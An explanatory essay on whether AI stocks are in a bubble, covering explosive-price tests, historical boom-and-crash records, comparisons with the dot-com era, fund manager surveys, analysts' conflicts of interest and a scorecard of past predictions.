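The usual starting assumption is that share prices follow a random walk, in which tomorrow's price is today's plus an unpredictable change. In an explosive period, the expected change grows with the price, so each rise tends to lead to a larger one. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) looks for such periods in four steps.

1. Take the first part of a share's daily price history and estimate delta in this equation: **today's price = constant + delta × yesterday's price + random change**. (The full version also includes recent price changes.) A delta of 1 is a random walk, and a delta above 1 is explosive.
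2. Subtract 1 from delta and multiply by the number of days. This gives the test score.
3. Add the next day's price and repeat, until the data run out. The window always starts on the same day and gets longer. Some other versions of the test move the starting day as well.
4. Date the start of a bubble from the day the score rises above a threshold, if it stays there for two months. Date the end from the day it falls below a second threshold, if it stays there for one month.

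With 1,000 days of prices, the starting threshold is about 0.7, which corresponds to a delta of 1.0007. A price that rose perfectly steadily by about 19% a year would reach it, even if profit had grown just as fast. Real prices are much less steady, which usually lowers the estimate, but the test still can't show whether prices soared because of optimism or because of profit growth.

Sarkar and Wells applied the test to twelve companies: Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir. Their new version of the test allows for prices that swing more in some periods than in others. An older version assumes steady swings, so it can wrongly flag a turbulent period as a bubble. The older version detected explosive prices at eleven of the twelve companies in 2022–2026, while the new one detected them at six.

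| Company | Explosive period |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, continuing in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, continuing in early 2026 |
| Micron | From October 2025, continuing in early 2026 |

The dates are inexact, because the paper's charts show Nvidia's episode between January and August 2024 but its text gives different dates. Broadcom, Palantir and ASML had shorter episodes, and Apple, Amazon and Microsoft had no lasting one. The Nasdaq index, which includes most large US technology companies, showed no explosive episode between 2020 and 2026.

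Chance alone could explain one of the six positive results, because about one random walk in ten passes the threshold. It is unlikely to explain all six, although share prices move together, which makes several false positives at once more likely. The test also misses some real bubbles. In most of Sarkar and Wells's simulations, it detected 64% to 98% of the bubbles they had built into the data.

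An explosive period can end without a crash. According to the test, Nvidia's was over by September 2024, yet its shares reached $147 that November, about eight times their price at the start of 2023. The test's dates for the dot-com bubble are April 1995 to September 2000. Even at its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, the Nasdaq was higher than in April 1995, so an investor who sold in April 1995 would have missed the boom and gained nothing from avoiding the crash.

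Wang and Chen recommend running such tests on the ratio of price to sales as well as on the price, to separate optimism from growth in the business. They review the methods and evidence without running new tests, and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They expect the strongest signs of a bubble at private AI developers, at software companies with thin profits and in speculative data-centre projects, and weaker signs at profitable chip makers.

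Sarkar and Wells found explosive prices mostly at chip makers. But their method needs years of daily prices, so they couldn't have tested OpenAI or a start-up. Nor could they have tested Anthropic, whose shares had traded for barely two weeks by early December.

### How often a boom ends in a crash

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every US industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, of which 21 crashed, defined as a fall of 40% within the following two years. The first row below gives the study's figure for an ordinary two-year period, as reported by Advisor Perspectives (2017).

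| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| Any two-year period | 14% |
| 50 percentage points | 20% |
| 100 percentage points | 53% |
| 150 percentage points | 80% |

A boom of this size therefore makes a crash nearly four times as likely. Yet average returns afterwards were about the same as the market's, because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. Health-care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for three years.

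Betting against a boom was difficult even when a crash followed. In the 21 crashes, prices peaked on average six months after the industry first qualified as a possible bubble, at a level 30% higher. Suppose a share trades at $100 when its industry qualifies, climbs to $130 and then falls 40%, to $78. An investor who bet against it at $100 would be right in the end, but would first have to withstand a 30% loss.

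The percentages are rough because the 40 cases are not independent. Four of them are different parts of the computer and electronics industry in the late 1990s.

Booms were more likely to end in a crash if they had more volatile prices, more sales of new shares, an accelerating rise in prices, or newer companies outperforming older ones. In the US data, fast sales growth did not help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't. AI companies' revenue is evidence against the claim that the industry has no customers, but judging by this record, it does not make a crash less likely.

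The signs in late 2026 were mixed. Anthropic had just made the largest initial public offering on record, and share prices had become much more volatile. But in booms that ended in a crash, the whole market's P/E had usually risen, and the S&P 500's had fallen. Some AI shares had already dropped far enough to count as a crash, including Nvidia's, which nearly halved in the autumn although its profit was still growing. A fall of that size doesn't prove that the earlier price was unjustifiable, and a price can be too high without ever crashing.

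### Comparison with 2000

The dot-com peak is the most common yardstick for overpricing. The table combines figures from ETF Trends, The Next Web (2026) and Fortune (2025) with the November P/Es given earlier.

| Measure | Around the 2000 peak | October 2025 to mid-2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, forward P/E | 25 | 21 | 17.7 |
| Technology sector, forward P/E | about 50 | 30–32 | about 17 |
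| S&P 500, Shiller P/E | 44 | 42 | – |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | 25% | 36% | – |
| S&P 500 technology and telecoms companies making a loss | 12% | 4% | – |

The Shiller P/E and the forward P/E seem to contradict each other. In mid-2026, the Shiller P/E was close to its dot-com peak, while the forward P/E was clearly below its own. The Shiller P/E divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years (Fortune, 2026), which makes fast-growing companies look expensive. If two companies both trade at 20 times last year's profit, the Shiller P/E is 23 for one whose profit grew 3% a year and 35 for one whose profit grew 15%.

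Averaging earnings over ten years helps during a building boom, because one or two exceptional years can't make a share look cheap, as they can with the forward P/E.

Comparisons of the largest companies can mislead too. In March 2024 Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, said the AI bubble was bigger than the 1990s bubble because the ten largest US companies had a higher forward P/E than the ten largest had then. The Irish Times' *Is the ‘AI bubble’ really worse than the dotcom years?* (2024) objected that the earlier ten included non-technology companies such as Walmart and Exxon Mobil.

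The clearest difference from 2000 is that the company at the centre of the boom is priced much lower relative to its profit. In 2000 that company was Cisco, which made the equipment that connected the internet, and it traded at more than 200 times its profit. Nvidia's after-tax operating profit over the past twelve months was $184 billion, according to figures in Dina's article, so its market value of just under $4 trillion in mid-November was about 22 times profit. Shareholders who overpay can lose money even if the company succeeds. Cisco's yearly revenue tripled in the 25 years after 2000, but its share price did not regain its March 2000 peak until December 2025.

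Other arguments that AI is safer than the dot-com boom have weakened. The Next Web noted that Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had produced a total of $350 billion of free cash flow in their latest financial years. By the autumn of 2026, free cash flow was negative at three of them. The low figure for the share of companies making losses also excludes private ones such as OpenAI. ETF Trends argues that speculation has moved into private markets, where it is harder to see and bet against.

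### What fund managers think

Each month Bank of America surveys professional investors. In November 2026 it questioned 169 of them, who together managed $461 billion.

EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that 34% of the fund managers surveyed chose an AI bubble as the top tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. That doesn't mean that 34% thought AI shares were a bubble, or that the group put the chance of one at 34%. The figure had been 23% in October, but part of the increase may have come from investors who had become less worried about bonds and so named another risk. According to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), the share most worried about a disorderly rise in bond yields fell to 13%, from 31–33% in the previous two months.

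Answers about spending and holdings are easier to interpret. A record 38% of respondents said companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut within six months (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). Only 16% wanted companies to raise their capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020 (*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*, 2026). When the bank asked where a credit crisis would most likely begin, respondents most often named the bonds of large cloud companies.

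Managers in the survey also report whether they hold more or less in technology shares than their benchmark, the index their clients judge them against. In November, the proportion holding more exceeded the proportion holding less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October.

October's figure was the highest since August 2020, according to 金融界. The bank collected those answers between 2 and 8 October, and Nvidia's shares set their record on the 6th. As a group, professional investors were therefore most committed to technology in the week its leading share peaked, and they became much more worried only after prices had fallen. In the October survey, 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. Many managers evidently saw the risk but kept the shares, perhaps because a manager who sells too early can lose clients long before a crash.

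### Who gains from a claim

Banks earn fees for selling new shares and also employ analysts who advise investors whether to buy them. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) showed that shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had sold them did worse than shares recommended by analysts at other banks. Patricia Dechow, Amy Hutton and Richard Sloan (2000) found that when companies sold new shares, analysts' forecasts of long-term profit growth were generally too high, and highest from analysts at the banks leading the sale. The more a bank earned in fees, the more growth its analysts predicted. Forecasts for Anthropic from the banks that sold its shares are therefore likely to be too high.

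Suppliers have a similar interest. Nvidia's statements to investors about how long chips last can affect both its sales and the value of its stake in OpenAI. Short sellers profit when a price falls. When Michael Burry accused technology companies of understating depreciation in November 2025, his fund had recently disclosed options that would pay off if shares in Nvidia and Palantir dropped.

Critics who own no shares can still gain readers and sales. Thompson said his first episode with Kedrosky, which argued that AI was a bubble, was one of his most popular. Doctorow has a book to sell. New Constructs, which sells research to investors, called Anthropic's offering "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility". A report saying the shares might be somewhat too expensive would probably have attracted less attention.

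Knowing who gains from a claim helps readers decide which numbers to check first, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. Zitron is a critic of AI companies, yet the OpenAI accounts he published are among the most reliable figures available on the company. Errors also don't always favor the interests of those who make them. Coatue, which invested in Anthropic, would have benefited from a high forecast, but its forecast for 2026 was far too low.

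### How a rising price can raise the forecasts

Even analysts with no conflict of interest tend to expect too much of fast-growing companies. Rafael La Porta showed in *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (1996) that shares in companies whose profits analysts expected to grow fastest over the long term later did worse than shares in those they expected to grow slowest.

Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, La Porta and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with data from 1981 to 2015. Shares in the tenth of companies with the lowest growth forecasts returned about 15% in the following year, while shares in the tenth with the highest forecasts returned about 3%. The companies that analysts favoured were more likely than others to become exceptional successes, but the analysts exaggerated how much more likely. A company that has just grown quickly resembles a future Google, and analysts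 gave that resemblance too much weight. Analysts could make a similar error with AI developers, but companies growing as fast as Anthropic are too rare to estimate the size of that error from this study.

A rising share price can add to the exaggeration. An analyst who recommends a share at $100 and sees it reach $200 has to drop the recommendation or find a reason why the share is worth more. The increase in forecast growth needed to justify the new price can look modest. If ten years of 10% growth justified the $100 price, ten years of about 18% growth would justify $200, because the extra growth compounds. The analyst may also raise the forecast on the assumption that other investors have learned something.

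A high price can also change the business itself by letting an AI developer raise more money and rent more computing power. This increases its suppliers' sales and, for a time, justifies higher forecasts for them too. The forward P/E doesn't show this, because the ratio stays the same if the price and the profit forecast both double.

Share prices and forecasts also rise together because both respond to good news, so a correlation doesn't show which caused which. In November 2026, share prices fell while forecasts stayed high. Analysts may have been judging the companies independently of the market, or they may have been slow to react. If they cut their forecasts over the following months without any bad results to explain it, that would suggest they were following the price.

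### The record of predictions

The table scores dated statements against results up to early December 2026. The two revenue forecasts from autumn 2025 come from Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* (2026). The prediction by Jurrien Timmer of the investment company Fidelity comes from Stocktwits' *Fidelity’s Jurrien Timmer Says It’s Still ‘Early Days’ For AI Bubble Talks*.

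| Source | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorow, December 2023 | Probably too few paying users to keep the largest models running | Wrong about running costs, at least at Anthropic |
| Slok, March 2024 | The AI bubble is bigger than that of the 1990s | No date to test; the S&P 500 was about 50% higher in October 2026 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Cut to $30 billion |
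| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | $30 billion of revenue in 2026 | Likely to reach about $35 billion |
| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | More than $15 billion of revenue in 2026 | Likely to reach about $53 billion |
| Coatue, January 2026 | $18 billion of revenue for Anthropic in 2026 | Too low by about two-thirds |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Internal revenue target for the fourth quarter | Run-rate about 20% short in November |
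| Timmer | The S&P 500 peaks in October 2026, then declines | Plausible so far; shares fell in the autumn |

Doctorow's reasoning in 2023 was more careful than his opening line, "Of course AI is a bubble." He argued that AI's mistakes would confine it to work where errors hardly matter but customers pay little, and work where errors matter so much that a person has to check everything, which removes the saving. He could not think of a low-risk use that customers would pay well for.

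Programming turned out to be close to one, perhaps because software can be tested automatically before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's customers now pay far more than it costs to serve them. But Doctorow also said revenue would have to cover the cost of new models, and OpenAI's revenue still doesn't.

Optimists have predicted AI companies' revenue more accurately than doubters for 2025 and 2026. According to Understanding AI, doubters thought OpenAI could not double its revenue in a single year, nor Anthropic triple its revenue. OpenAI is on course to multiply its revenue by about 2.7 and Anthropic by more than eleven. Even Anthropic forecast less than a third of the revenue it is likely to earn. OpenAI's missed target suggests that optimists may not do as well in 2027, because companies that have beaten their forecasts tend to set more ambitious ones.

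Correctly forecasting AI revenue was not enough to predict share prices. Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone had forecast, yet the technology sector's forward P/E fell by nearly half. Oracle's shares fell to a three-year low, so an investor who bet against them because they expected weak AI demand would have made money despite being wrong about demand.

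Kedrosky told Thompson that a dollar of announced AI spending had once added two dollars to a company's market value, but that since about November 2025 such announcements had reduced it. The share-price reactions described earlier mostly fit this account, apart from a few rises such as Meta's in January 2026. He gave no date when he predicted that the building boom will end in a series of crashes, so nobody can judge that larger prediction yet.

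Timmer's forecast is more useful than most because it is precise enough to be proved wrong. A new record for the S&P 500 would show that he was mistaken. He based the forecast on the path of share prices during the dot-com boom. If it came true, that would be only weak support for his method, since many forecasters publish such comparisons and people remember the ones that worked.

Thompson changed his mind for a reason that others could check. He had believed that revenue could not keep up with spending, and then revenue accelerated. If revenue stalls, he should return to his earlier view by the same reasoning. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is the first evidence of a stall, but Anthropic's revenue run-rate grew 14% in October alone.

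### Questions to ask about a new claim

1. Which meaning of "bubble" does it use? Evidence of explosive prices, for example, doesn't show that companies are building too many data centres.
2. Which revenue figure does it rely on, and from which month? Anthropic's run-rate was $14 billion in February 2026 and $81 billion in October, so an argument built on the earlier number may have been reasonable then and be worthless now.
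3. By when should it come true? A warning of a crash "eventually" can never fail, and neither can a promise that the investment will pay off "in the long run".
4. What would refute it? High rental prices for computing power, after many new data centres have opened, would count against a claim of overbuilding. Two quarters of flat combined revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI would count against a claim that demand is secure.
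5. Who gains if people believe it? If the answer is the person making the claim, look for the same figures in audited accounts, or from someone who would have preferred them to be different.
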